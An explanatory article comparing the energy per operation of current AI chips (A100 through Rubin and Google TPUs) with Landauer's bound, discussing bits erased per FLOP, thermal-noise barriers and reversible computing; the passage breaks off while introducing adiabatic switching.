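# How far AI chips are from the thermodynamic limit on energy per operation

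## Landauer's bound and the energy today's AI chips use per operation

AI chips are processors designed to do the very large numbers of additions and multiplications that neural networks require. They turn nearly all the electrical energy they use into heat, and physics sets a minimum for part of that heat. According to Landauer's principle, named after the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this minimum, the Landauer bound, is about 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules. Today's chips use far more than that for each arithmetic operation. The size of the gap affects how far AI computing can grow on a given supply of electricity, because the further chips are from the limit, the more their efficiency might improve.

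Published estimates of the remaining gap differ by a factor of about a billion. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, put the best logic gates about 10⁵ times above the bound, using a figure from a 2014 review by the computer scientist Igor Markov. Byriukov (2026) puts current hardware about 10¹⁰ times above it, in a passing remark in *Optimal Space-Time Tradeoffs for LCP-Based Similarity Retrieval*, a paper about search algorithms. The research group Epoch AI sees room for about a 200-fold improvement, and Michael Frank, a specialist in reversible computing, sees room for about a 10-fold improvement.

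These figures measure different things. Zhu and Zhu's number is for a logic gate, one of the small circuits, such as AND or NOT, that make up adders and multipliers. Byriukov does not name an operation or show a calculation. Epoch AI asks how efficient conventional chips with real wires can become, and Frank starts from the energy a transistor circuit needs to switch reliably, so neither uses the Landauer bound as the limit.

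### Why erasing a bit releases heat

In his 1961 paper *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*, Landauer pictured a stored bit as a particle that can rest in either of two valleys separated by a ridge. The left valley stands for 0 and the right for 1. A reset must leave the particle on the right, wherever it began. Someone who knows where the particle is can do this without using any net energy. If it is on the left, they can push it over the ridge and recover the energy of the push by braking it on the way down. If it is already on the right, they don't need to do anything.

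A computer, however, applies the same force whatever the bit's value, and without friction no single force can bring the particle to rest on the right from both valleys. Landauer argued this by considering the motion backwards in time. If one force could do it, the reversed force would have to send a particle at rest on the right sometimes to the left valley and sometimes to the right valley. But the laws of mechanics allow only one outcome from one starting point. With friction, a strong push can drive the particle to the far right from either valley, and damping lets it settle there by turning energy into heat.

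The second law of thermodynamics sets the minimum heat released by erasing a bit. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, and a bit that is certain to be 1 has none. Merging the two states into one therefore lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy ΔS by absorbing heat TΔS, so the heat is at least kT ln 2 for one bit and nkT ln 2 for n independent bits. At 300 K, the minimum for one bit is 1.381×10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or 2.87×10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for at most 3.5×10²⁰ erasures. The bound is proportional to temperature. At 45 °C, the cooling water temperature NVIDIA specifies for its newest systems, it is only 6 per cent higher than at 300 K.

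Landauer called a device logically irreversible if its output does not determine its inputs. A NOT gate is reversible because its input can be worked out from its output. An AND gate is irreversible because an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. However, a reversible step can also compute AND. Landauer described a three-bit device that leaves the first two bits alone and flips the third when both of them are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends as the AND of the other two, which are still available. Every such step needs a fresh 0 and leaves extra bits behind, so a long program fills the memory with intermediate results, and clearing them erases information, which is irreversible. Landauer concluded that useful computers cannot avoid irreversible steps. Researchers in reversible computing later disputed this. The dispute matters because Landauer's bound sets a minimum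 energy for losing information, not for arithmetic itself.

Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested the principle in 2012 with a microscopic glass bead that a laser trap held in one of two wells. As they slowed the process, the average heat released per reset approached kT ln 2. *A Hot Mess*, by the philosopher of physics John Norton, rejects the usual derivation. Norton argues that a memory holding data is in one definite state and acquires the extra entropy only when the erasure procedure lets it wander at random. He calculates that completing any molecular-scale step with 20-to-1 odds of success creates at least 3k of entropy, about four times k ln 2. If he is right, the practical minimum is somewhat higher than Landauer's and depends on how the machine works, but this would do little to close the gap, which is a factor of many millions.

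### From a chip's rating to joules per operation

The energy a chip uses per operation is its power in watts divided by the number of operations it does each second. Efficiency is usually given as the inverse, in floating-point operations per joule (FLOP/J). Both the power and the operation rate depend on conventions, and a careless choice can change the result by a factor of two or much more.

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or one multiplication of numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. Neural networks mostly multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total, and chipmakers count that pair as two FLOPs. For example, NVIDIA rates Rubin, its newest graphics processing unit (GPU) for AI, at 35 petaFLOPS, or 35×10¹⁵ FLOPs per second. The analysts Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) report in *Vera Rubin* that the chip has 224 processor blocks, each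 of which does 32,768 four-bit multiply-adds per clock cycle, at 2.38 billion cycles a second. That comes to 17.5×10¹⁵ multiply-adds a second, half the rated number of FLOPs. Counting a multiply-add as one operation therefore doubles the energy per operation calculated for the same hardware.

Precision is the number of bits that store each number, which is 16 in FP16, 8 in FP8 and 4 in FP4. Shorter numbers need smaller multipliers and less data traffic, so a chip can process more of them per joule. On the H100, a GPU that NVIDIA rates at up to 700 watts, the general-purpose circuits do 34 teraFLOPS (34×10¹² FLOP per second) at 64 bits, while the tensor cores, circuits built for multiplying matrices, do about 1,980 at FP8. At the same power rating, that is a 58-fold difference in FLOP/J within one chip. An FP4 operation also does less work than an FP16 one, so the two are not really equivalent.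 NVIDIA describes its version of FP4 as sharing an 8-bit scale factor among every 16 numbers, which brings the storage to about 4.5 bits per number.

A chip's speed rating can be dense or sparse. A dense rating counts the operations the chip can do on arbitrary numbers. A sparse rating assumes that half the values in one of the matrices are zero, in a fixed pattern, and counts the operations the chip skips as if it had done them. This doubles the advertised speed of most of NVIDIA's chips. The H100's specifications list 1,979 teraFLOPS in FP16, but according to a footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet, the figure is half that without sparsity. Chu and colleagues report that programmers largely ignored the feature because forcing half the values to zero reduced accuracy too much. Dense ratings are therefore the fairer basis, and sparse ones would make every chip look up to twice as close to the limit.

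Rated power, or thermal design power, is the most heat that the cooling has to remove in sustained operation. It covers the whole package, including memory and the links to other chips, so dividing it by peak speed counts energy used for other tasks as energy used for arithmetic. Rated power also depends partly on how the chip is configured. NVIDIA rates the B200 at 9 petaFLOPS of dense FP4 at 1,000 watts and 10 at 1,200 watts, so 20 per cent more power gives only 11 per cent more speed, and each operation uses more energy. The chip also may not be able to sustain its peak speed at its rated power. NVIDIA gives the same peak speed, 312 teraFLOPS, for the 300-watt and 400-watt versions of the A100, its main AI chip of 2020.

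The table uses dense ratings and, for most of the chips, maximum rated power. The B200 rows are for its 1,000-watt setting; at 1,200 watts, an FP4 operation would use 0.12 picojoules (pJ, 10⁻¹² joules) instead of 0.11. NVIDIA's page for Rubin doesn't list the chip's wattage, so the 2,300-watt figure comes from Chu and colleagues. For Google's AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), the power is each chip's share of the total for a whole installation. According to Google's *Ironwood* (2025), 9,216 of these seventh-generation chips deliver 42.5 exaFLOPS (42.5×10¹⁸ FLOP per second) on nearly 10 megawatts.

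| Chip | Precision | Dense petaFLOPS | Watts | pJ per FLOP | FLOP/J | Multiple of kT ln 2 at 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | FP16 | 0.312 | 400 | 1.28 | 7.8×10¹¹ | 4.5×10⁸ |
| NVIDIA H100 | FP16 | 0.99 | 700 | 0.71 | 1.4×10¹² | 2.5×10⁸ |
| NVIDIA H100 | FP8 | 1.98 | 700 | 0.35 | 2.8×10¹² | 1.2×10⁸ |
| NVIDIA B200 | FP16 | 2.25 | 1,000 | 0.44 | 2.3×10¹² | 1.5×10⁸ |
| NVIDIA B200 | FP4 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.11 | 9.0×10¹² | 3.9×10⁷ |
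| NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra | FP4 | 15 | 1,400 | 0.093 | 1.1×10¹³ | 3.3×10⁷ |
| Google Ironwood | FP8 | 4.6 | about 1,085 (share of installation) | 0.24 | 4.3×10¹² | 8.2×10⁷ |
| NVIDIA Rubin | FP16 | 4 | 2,300 | 0.58 | 1.7×10¹² | 2.0×10⁸ |
| NVIDIA Rubin | FP4 | 35 | 2,300 | 0.066 | 1.5×10¹³ | 2.3×10⁷ |

Energy per FLOP fell by a factor of about 20 from the A100 in FP16 to Rubin in FP4, mostly because the numbers got shorter. At a constant 16 bits, it fell by a factor of only 2.2, and Rubin uses more energy per FLOP than the B200. Chu and colleagues attribute this to NVIDIA doubling the width of the tensor cores for FP4 and FP8 while leaving the 16-bit circuits unchanged. The 16-bit comparison may overstate Rubin's energy use, since it assumes a draw of 2,300 watts and the chip may well draw less in 16-bit work, but the design clearly favors lower precision. Shortening numbers cannot keep cutting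 energy at this rate, because few bits are left to remove.

Google's newest chips, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for serving models, reach 12.6 and 10.1 petaFLOPS in FP4. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives no wattage, only "up to 2x better performance-per-watt" than Ironwood. At face value, that would mean roughly 0.12 pJ per FLOP. However, the gain may come more from lower precision than from better efficiency, because the TPU 8t handles FP4 directly, which by itself doubles the speed of its matrix unit.

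The last column of the table assumes one bit erasure per FLOP. An ordinary multiplier erases many bits per operation, so the column overstates the distance to what such a circuit could achieve. It still helps in assessing the two figures from 2026. A gap of 10⁵ per gate is compatible with one of 10⁸ per FLOP, since a FLOP takes a great many gate operations and also requires moving data. The figure of 10¹⁰ is harder to defend for AI work. The H100 comes near it only at 64 bits on its general-purpose circuits, where 700 watts and 34 teraFLOPS give a gap of about 7×10⁹. In the formats that neural networks use, the same chip is 40 to 80 times closer to the bound than Byriukov's remark suggests.

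### Energy in real use

A chip in use rarely runs at its rated speed or power. Its arithmetic circuits must wait for data from memory or other chips, and the package still draws power while they wait. The energy per useful FLOP is the power drawn divided by the useful FLOPs completed per second, and it can be well above the rated figure even when the chip runs below its power limit.

In Byriukov's measurements on an H100, power draw was only loosely related to how busy the GPU was. A conventional vector search kept the GPU busy 97 per cent of the time and drew 283 watts, while Byriukov's own search method kept it busy 99 per cent of the time and drew 128 watts. This statistic counts the GPU as busy whenever a program is running on it, however few of its circuits are at work. Byriukov's method drew less power but was slower, and it used slightly more energy per query (0.48 joules against 0.43),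 so power draw alone is not a reliable measure of efficiency. The experiment gives no figure in joules per FLOP because Byriukov counted queries, not FLOPs.

The building also adds to the energy used per operation. NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* gives the ratio of a site's total power to the power that reaches the computing equipment as 1.25 for Blackwell systems and 1.1 for Rubin systems. It also says that up to 40 per cent of the power at very large sites can be lost before it reaches the computers, though part of that is capacity held in reserve, not energy turned into heat. If an H100 draws its full 700 watts while running at 40 per cent of its rated FP16 speed, each operation uses 1.8 pJ instead of 0.71 pJ. A site ratio of 1.25 raises this to 2.2 pJ, which is 7.7×10⁸ times kT ln 2 and about three times the figure in the table.

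Ratings for whole sites need the same care. NVIDIA's specification for a 100-megawatt site lists 40,000 Rubin GPUs and 1.4×10²¹ FLOP per second of dense FP4. That works out to 0.071 pJ per FLOP including cooling and networking, barely more than the figure in the table for the chip alone. But 100 megawatts shared among 40,000 GPUs is 2,500 watts each, and the overhead for cooling leaves about 2,270 watts for the GPU, its share of the other processors and the network. The GPU alone can draw 2,300 watts, so the chips in such a site must run below full power. The specified speed is nevertheless the full rating of 35 petaFLOPS multiplied by 40,000, so the energy per operation in practice will be higher than 0.071 pJ.

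## How many bits a floating-point operation erases

Converting Landauer's bound into a limit in FLOP/J requires knowing how many bits each FLOP erases. At 300 K, the bound allows at most 3.5×10²⁰ bit erasures per joule, and dividing that figure by the number of bits erased per FLOP gives the limit.

It is hard to determine how many bits a floating-point operation (FLOP) erases. In *Energy-Efficient Algorithms*, Demaine, Lynch and colleagues (2016) considered a 64-bit computation on an Intel server processor. It erases 64 bits if it only overwrites one register, but 4.3 billion if every transistor on the chip discards a bit. They guessed that the true number was somewhere in between. For neural-network arithmetic, plausible counts still differ by a factor of more than a million, depending on whether they are based on the numbers going in and out, the gates, or the larger calculation that the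 FLOP belongs to.

### Inputs against output

The simplest way to count erased bits is to subtract the number of bits that come out of an operation from the number that go in. Adding or multiplying two n-bit numbers produces one n-bit number, so it erases at least n bits unless the machine keeps a copy of the inputs. A multiply-add takes in three n-bit numbers (the two factors and the running total) and outputs only the new total, so it erases 2n bits in two FLOPs, or again n bits per FLOP.

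Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, starts from 8 erasures per operation for 8-bit numbers, adds a little for intermediate steps and rounds the total to 10. Dividing 3×10²⁰ erasures per joule by 10 gives a limit of 3×10¹⁹ FLOP/J. The note puts current chips at about 10¹³ FLOP/J, which is 6.5 orders of magnitude below the limit, or a factor of about three million.

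This comparison mixes two precisions. The 10¹³ FLOP/J figure is close to the B200's FP4 rating, but the figure of 10 erasures per operation is for 8-bit numbers. In FP8 the B200 performs about 4.5×10¹² FLOP/J, and the gap to the limit grows to 6.9 orders of magnitude.

The difference hardly matters for Forethought's purpose, which is to estimate how far an "intelligence explosion" could go, a period in which AI systems rapidly speed up the development of better AI. Forethought adds about 6 orders of magnitude from chip technology to about 12 from better software and another 5 from making more chips and running them on energy captured on Earth. The software figure is the midpoint of a range from 9 to 15. The choice of 10 erasures per FLOP matters more. It allows only two bits for intermediate steps, far fewer than ordinary circuits erase. With 512 erasures per FLOP, a figure that comes from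 actual multiplier designs, the same calculation would leave 4.8 orders of magnitude of possible improvement instead of 6.5.

### What exact multiplication loses

When a chip multiplies two n-bit numbers and keeps n bits, most of the information loss comes from rounding. The full product can be 2n bits long, and a multiplier that keeps all of it loses much less information.

The 4-bit case is small enough to check by hand. Each factor is a whole number from 0 to 15, so there are 256 equally likely pairs, or 8 bits of information, but only 90 different products. The product 225 can only come from 15 × 15, while 12 can come from six pairs, counting 3 × 4 and 4 × 3 separately. When m pairs share a product, the product alone is log₂ m bits short of identifying the pair. This loss averages 1.9 bits over all 256 pairs, so the product retains 6.1 of the original 8 bits. Rounding the product to 4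 bits erases at least another 2.1 bits.

The worst case is a product of zero, which 31 pairs of factors can produce, so identifying the original pair takes log₂ 31, or 4.95, extra bits. A circuit that always saved enough bits to recover the factors would therefore need 5 extra bits. *Energy Recovery and Logical Reversibility in Adiabatic CMOS Multiplier*, by Hänninen, Lu and colleagues, gives the same number as the theoretical minimum for a full 4-bit multiplication.

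The loss grows very slowly for larger numbers. Pippenger (2004), in *The Average Amount of Information Lost in Multiplication*, proved that for two factors drawn at random from 1 to N, the average loss grows only as log log N. The lower bound rests on Paul Erdős's result that an N-by-N multiplication table contains fewer than N² different numbers, by a factor of roughly (log N)^0.086, so the products cannot carry all the information in the factors. The upper bound uses the fact that a product cannot come from more pairs than it has divisors, and numbers up to N have only about ln N divisors on average. Since each factor has log₂ N bits, going from 8 bits to 16 doubles the inputs-against-output count but adds only a small, roughly constant amount to the loss from multiplying, and rounding accounts for the rest of the count.

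The loss also depends on which numbers are multiplied. As Pippenger shows, if the two factors are primes from two separate sets, the product determines both, so multiplying loses no information. Multiplying numbers with many small prime factors can lose far more than the average, on the order of log N / log log N bits. The values in a neural network also aren't uniformly random. They tend to cluster near zero, so each carries fewer than n bits and there is less information to lose.

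Addition loses more information than multiplication, because many more pairs of inputs give the same result. *Quantifying Irreversible Information Loss in Digital Circuits* (Hänninen, Lent and Snider, 2014) calculated that adding two 8-bit numbers loses 7.3 bits on average, even if the adder keeps the full 9-bit sum. But a machine that also keeps one of the inputs loses nothing, since it can recover the other by subtraction.

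### Erasures inside the circuit

Real multipliers lose far more information than multiplication requires, because they are built from many small gates and each gate loses some. A NAND gate, for example, outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. If its four possible input pairs are equally likely, the inputs carry 2 bits of information. The output is 1 three times out of four, so it carries only 0.81 bits, and the gate loses 1.19 bits on average.

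Hänninen and colleagues designed a 4-bit multiplier with about 140 NAND and NOR gates. They assumed that each gate erases up to 2 bits, which gives 280 bits per multiplication, 56 times the minimum of 5. At 1.19 bits per gate, the total would be about 170. They expect the number to grow with the square of the word length, so the 280 bits would become about 1,100 for an 8-bit multiplier.

Joseph Carlsmith used a lower figure in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Part of the report calculates how many FLOPs an ideal computer could do on the brain's power budget of about 20 watts. At body temperature, 20 watts allows 7×10²¹ erasures per second, or 9×10²⁰ FLOPs per second at 8 erasures per FLOP. Carlsmith then used a count of 8n² erasures per n-bit multiplication, which a 2011 paper by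 Hänninen and others gives for the most efficient multiplier design it compared. At 8 bits, this is 512 erasures, which lowers the limit to about 10¹⁹ FLOPs per second.

Carlsmith says that actual digital computers erase even more, about one bit each time a transistor switches. An 8-bit digital multiplier has about 3,000 transistors, according to a 1998 paper by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar. But 3,000 erasures is best treated as an upper figure, because not every transistor switches in every multiplication and several transistors together produce each gate's single output bit. A two-input NAND or NOR gate in CMOS has four transistors, so 140 gates scaled up to 8 bits would have about 2,200 transistors. The counts of 1,100 and 3,000 therefore describe circuits of roughly the same size. Epoch AI also counts switches in its limit for conventional chips, at 30 to 3,000 per FLOP.

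The number of bits erased also depends on the choice of gates. Hänninen and colleagues simulated an 8-bit adder with the same overall layout but different sets of gates. On average, it lost 38 bits with XOR, AND and OR gates, 48 with majority gates, which output whichever value at least two of their three inputs share, and 112 with NAND gates alone. The mathematical operation of addition itself loses only 7.3 bits.

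Much of this excess arises because each gate operates separately from the rest of the circuit. Suppose two wires carry copies of the same random bit. Together they hold one bit of information, but resetting each wire separately releases at least as much heat as erasing two bits. *Thermodynamics of computing with circuits* (2018), by Wolpert and Kolchinsky, describes a case in which gates running in parallel release 2kT ln 2 more heat than the Landauer bound for their joint operation. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) calls this kind of loss "modularity cost". Engineers can reduce it by dividing the work among gates differently.

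### A whole matrix multiplication

Most of a neural network's work is multiplying matrices, which a machine could in principle do while avoiding nearly all the erasures. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes 2n³ FLOPs, because each of the n² results is a sum of n products, but the inputs are only 2n² numbers of b bits each.

Suppose the machine keeps those inputs until the end. It can then add each exact product to a running total without losing information, because the factors are still in memory and subtracting their product would restore the old total. When a total is complete, the machine copies out the rounded result and runs its steps backwards, which returns the working memory to zero without erasing it. This technique, called uncomputing, roughly doubles the number of steps. Only the inputs are left to erase, and only if nothing else uses them. That is at most 2n²b bits for 2n³ FLOPs,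 or b/n bits per FLOP. With 8-bit numbers and n = 4,096, a common layer width in language models, this is 1/512 of a bit per FLOP.

Demaine and colleagues analyze algorithms by how many bits they erase, as well as by running time and memory. One of their problems, finding the shortest route between every pair of V points in a network, has the structure of matrix multiplication, but with addition in place of multiplication and "take the smaller" in place of addition. A standard program keeps overwriting w-bit numbers and erases on the order of wV³ log V bits. Their version logs its steps while it calculates one entry of the matrix, keeps the answer, and runs the log backwards before starting the next entry. Only replacing the old entry still erases bits, so the total falls by a factor of V, to the order of wV² log V. The running time rises by at most a constant factor, and the log takes up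 little memory compared with the matrices. Ordinary matrix multiplication should be easier to treat this way, because subtraction can undo a sum, while taking the smaller of two numbers discards the other.

There is also a physical argument that the energy used by a matrix multiplication need not grow with its number of FLOPs. *Matrix Multiplication in Quadratic Time and Energy?* (Valiant, 2023) describes a theoretical device that splits a unit of some material, most plausibly light, into n equal shares. Each share flows to an output channel if the matrix has a 1 in that position and to a waste channel if it has a 0. The amount that collects in an output channel gives one entry of the result, with no separate step for each addition. In this design, the energy grows roughly as n² instead of n³. The splitters would have to be accurate to much better than one part in n², and the method fails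 once each share is down to about one photon. Unlike uncomputing, the method does not rely on avoiding erasures, but both suggest that a single FLOP is an arbitrary unit for a physical limit.

### The B200 under each count

In FP8, the B200 uses about 0.22 pJ per FLOP, or 7.7×10⁷ times kT ln 2. Dividing that multiple by the number of bits erased per FLOP gives the chip's gap from the thermodynamic limit for each way of counting erasures.

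| Basis of the count | Bits erased per FLOP | Limit at 300 K (FLOP/J) | Gap for the B200 in FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole matrix multiplication, n = 4,096 | 1/512 | 1.8×10²³ | 4×10¹⁰ |
| Inputs against output, as rounded by Forethought | 10 | 3.5×10¹⁹ | 8×10⁶ |
| Economical 8-bit multiplier, used by Carlsmith | 512 | 6.8×10¹⁷ | 1.5×10⁵ |
| One erasure per transistor in an 8-bit multiplier | 3,000 | 1.2×10¹⁷ | 2.6×10⁴ |

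The two multiplier rows are off by up to a factor of two because a multiply-add is two FLOPs and they count only the bits erased by the multiplication. If the multiplication erases 512 bits and the addition erases 112, as in the NAND adder, the average is 312 bits per FLOP and the gap is 2.5×10⁵ instead of 1.5×10⁵. A real chip adds into a wider running total, which would erase more bits and make the gap somewhat smaller than 2.5×10⁵.

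These rows also assume whole numbers. An FP8 number uses several of its bits for an exponent, so the part the chip multiplies is at most 4 bits long, about the size of Hänninen's multiplier. But floating-point circuits must also add the exponents and align the products before summing them. The multiplier rows are therefore only rough estimates for FP8 hardware, though an error of several times would still be small compared with the differences between the rows.

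### Whether avoidable erasures belong in the limit

A count of 512 or 3,000 includes erasures that the circuit makes but the task does not need. Including them makes sense for engineers who plan to keep operating ordinary gates in the usual way, because gates operated that way cannot avoid them. It is harder to justify in a limit on computing in general. The multiplier of Hänninen and colleagues, for example, makes up to 280 erasures per multiplication in its usual mode. The same gates erase nothing in a second mode, in which the clock signals hold each stage's result until the later stages have finished and then undo the stages in reverse order.

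Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, goes furthest in this direction. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, he believes that good enough hardware could perform extremely complex computations with almost no bit erasures. He thinks uncomputing adds only modest overhead and that most of the difficulty is in building the hardware. He also sees no reason to treat irreversible operations as the natural unit of computation. His example is a hypothetical protein that multiplies by a large matrix directly. To avoid erasing information, the matrix's effect would have to be reversible, as with unitary matrices, which leave the length of a vector unchanged. Christiano considers such matrices just as useful for deep learning as matrices in general.

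The physicists Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel, whom Carlsmith also consulted, expected more erasures. Kaplan thought that computing systems generally erase about one bit per operation, because they seldom do much with a bit before discarding it. Riedel pointed out that perception discards most incoming data, as when a person dodging a rock needs to know only whether to go left or right. These are good reasons to expect many erasures in the brain or in current software, but they do not show that arithmetic requires them. The b/n argument shows that matrix multiplication requires far fewer than one per FLOP.

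If the limit counts only the erasures that the task needs, it doesn't depend on the number of FLOPs. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts current AI hardware 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times above the thermodynamic limit for each token, the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step. It uses a figure of 5×10⁻⁴ watt-hours, or 1.8 joules, per token, so the gap implies only about 6 to 60 erasures for the roughly 10¹² FLOPs behind each token. On Christiano's view, even a count this low is not absurd, and Landauer's bound sets almost no minimum for the energy of a FLOP. Any larger minimum has to come from the energy needed to switch a bit reliably.

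## How much energy a reliable switch needs, and whether it must become heat

Debates about the minimum energy of a switch often confuse three quantities. The average heat from a slow, ideal erasure of one bit is kT ln 2, or about 0.7 kT. The energy barrier that stops thermal noise from flipping a bit is about 40 kT. The heat a CMOS gate actually releases when it switches is about 120,000 kT for 2022 technology, as implied by figures in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023) that include the wires and inputs the gate drives. Estimates that put chips close to their limit generally assume that the barrier energy must become heat each time a bit switches. This happens in conventional circuits, but physics does not require it.

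### The barrier against thermal noise

Thermal noise occasionally gives a small system much more energy than its average. The chance of a fluctuation of size E falls as e^(−E/kT). If noise has to supply an energy E to flip a bit, the chance of an error is about e^(−E/kT), so keeping errors to one in r requires

E ≥ kT ln r.

The same formula applies to leakage. An energy barrier holds electrons back when a transistor is off. To make the off current r times smaller than the on current, the barrier must be about kT ln r higher per electron when the transistor is off than when it is on.

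Frank applied the formula to whole computers in *Approaching the Physical Limits of Computing* (2005). Keeping the error rate to 10⁻¹⁷ takes 39 kT per bit, which at room temperature is about 1 electronvolt (1.6×10⁻¹⁹ joules, the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt). He doubted that the energy per bit would ever fall much below this, because the resulting errors would spoil large computations.

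The exact error rate matters little, since making a switch ten times more reliable adds only 2.3 kT. A chip that does 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second, each taking 500 gate operations, would make about five errors a second at an error rate of 10⁻¹⁷ per operation. Cutting that to one error a year would raise the barrier to about 58 kT. Tolerating more errors does not save much energy either, since an error rate of one in a million still requires 14 kT.

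Frank also argued that cooling the chip doesn't help. Discarding an energy of kT ln r creates k ln r of entropy at any temperature, and a refrigerator has to move that entropy into a room at about 300 K, which takes as much energy as the cooling saved. In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) stored a bit in the position of a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconductor. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, reports that flipping the bit at −269 °C takes about five times the Landauer bound for that temperature, but that refrigeration considerably shrinks the device's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. The bound is about 72 times lower at −269 °C than at 300 K, but even an ideal refrigerator would use enough energy to cancel that saving, so the total would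 be about five times the room-temperature bound.

### Reliable erasure at close to kT ln 2

The main objection to treating 40 kT as the minimum heat is that a machine can recover the energy of a barrier. Landauer's picture of a particle in one of two valleys shows how. Suppose the ridge between the valleys is 40 kT high. The machine gradually lowers the ridge until the particle moves freely between them. It then slowly raises the floor of the left valley by 40 kT, restores the ridge, and lowers the left floor to its original height.

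Raising the floor takes work only while the particle is on it. When the left floor is E above the right one, the particle is on the left with probability 1/(1 + e^(E/kT)). The average work is therefore

∫₀^∞ dE / (1 + e^(E/kT)) = kT ln 2.

Stopping at 40 kT instead of infinity changes the result negligibly and leaves a chance of about 4×10⁻¹⁸ that the particle is in the wrong valley. The average work stays low because the particle has almost always left before the floor gets high. Moving the ridge adds little work because the particle is hardly ever on top of it. A single erasure can take several kT or almost nothing. *The Thermodynamic Cost of Erasing Information in Finite-time* (Giorgini, Eichhorn and colleagues, 2022) derives the whole distribution of the work as well as its average. A chip's power consumption depends on the average.

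Defenders of the 40 kT minimum reply that the mechanism that moves the ridge and the valley floors must itself be stable against noise, so it must dissipate a barrier energy of its own. But this mechanism makes the same movements in every cycle, whatever the value of the bit, so it holds no information that needs erasing and can recover the energy it supplies. One proposal is a spinning wheel with electric charges fixed to its rim, which raise and lower the valley floors as they pass. In principle, then, high reliability does not require 40 kT of heat per erasure.

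Frank accepts that more complicated erasure methods can come closer to kT ln 2. He says his minimum of 1 electronvolt applies to conventional designs, which erase a bit by throwing away its signal energy. He adds that the alternatives are generally slower, and that most analyses of them ignore the energy needed to run the control mechanism, which can be substantial. The dispute is then about engineering, especially speed.

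### What faster erasure costs

Erasing a bit at exactly kT ln 2 would take forever, because the system has to stay in equilibrium throughout. *Finite-time Landauer principle* (2020) finds that the minimum work for an erasure lasting time t is kT ln 2 plus a term proportional to 1/t. This term depends on the device and is larger for a bit whose physical state is more spread out. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (Rolandi, Abiuso and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 1/t relationship for computers that exploit thermal noise. It also lists energy uses that the formula omits, including precise timing, voltage switching, leakage and moving data, and says that together these typically raise the energy of computation many orders of magnitude above Landauer's value.

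Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet (2022), in *Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling*, analyzed a bit stored as the presence or absence of a single particle, such as an electron. Their result suggests that the shortest time for an erasure is about ħ/kT, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. At 300 K this is 25 femtoseconds, about 16,000 times shorter than a clock cycle of NVIDIA's Rubin. Gigahertz speeds therefore don't rule out erasure near the Landauer bound. But no one has built a processor out of such bits, and the 1/t term is much larger for an ordinary transistor circuit, with its resistance and many electrons.

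### Frank's estimate for conventional CMOS

A conventional CMOS circuit does not recover its signal energy. To turn a 1 into a 0, it connects a wire to ground, and the energy stored on the wire becomes heat. The energy needed for reliability does limit the efficiency of circuits of this kind, and Frank and Edwards calculated how much more efficient they could become. Frank was then at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center. He is now senior scientist at Vaire, a London company that develops reversible chips, so he has a commercial interest in the answer.

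Frank and Edwards start from the semiconductor industry's technology roadmap, which projects only about a twofold improvement in switching energy between 2022 and 2037. They think perhaps another factor of four remains before thermal noise becomes a problem, for a total factor of eight, which they round to "only ~10×".

The remaining room is so small because noise acts on each transistor channel, the strip of silicon that carries the current, and a channel uses far less energy than a whole logic gate. A transistor has one to four channels, and the simplest logic gate has two transistors. The wiring, stray capacitance, larger transistors and the several other gates that each output has to drive (its fan-out) multiply the energy by another 30 to 40. *Continued Efficiency Scaling of General Digital Compute via Reversible Computing* (Frank, 2022) projects about 14 electrons and 80 kT of gate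 energy per channel in 2037. Designers cannot cut the energy per channel much further without frequent errors, even though the whole logic gate still uses tens of thousands of kT.

The factor of 8 is a judgment about safety margins rather than a derived bound. Sandia National Laboratories' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency* allows for up to a 50-fold reduction from today's transistor gate energy of about 5 attojoules (aJ, 10⁻¹⁸ joules), if designers can lower voltages aggressively. That would leave 0.1 aJ, or 24 kT, which gives an error chance of about one in 3×10¹⁰ by the formula above. Few large computations could run on switches that unreliable, so the 8-fold reduction is more realistic for ordinary logic.

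Frank and Edwards also compare the limit with a real chip, the H100, which they say uses 253 femtojoules (fJ, 10⁻¹⁵ joules) per FP8 operation. But the inputs they list, 700 watts and 3.96 petaFLOPS, give 177 fJ. A draw of 1,000 watts would give 253 fJ. The 3.96 petaFLOPS figure is also the chip's rating for sparse matrices, and at the dense rating an operation takes 354 fJ. Switching one gate and its load takes roughly 0.5 fJ, so each operation uses as much energy as about 700 gate switches. A tenfold improvement would lower this to 35 fJ per operation, or 2.8×10¹³ FLOP/J, if memory and data links improved as much as the gates.

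### Recovering the signal energy

Adiabatic switching avoids the loss by changing voltages gradually. A wire with capacitance C stores a charge Q = CV at voltage V. Charging it abruptly from a supply at that voltage draws QV = CV² of energy. The wire stores half of this energy, and the resistance of the path turns the other half, ½CV², into heat. Discharging the wire abruptly turns the stored half into heat too.

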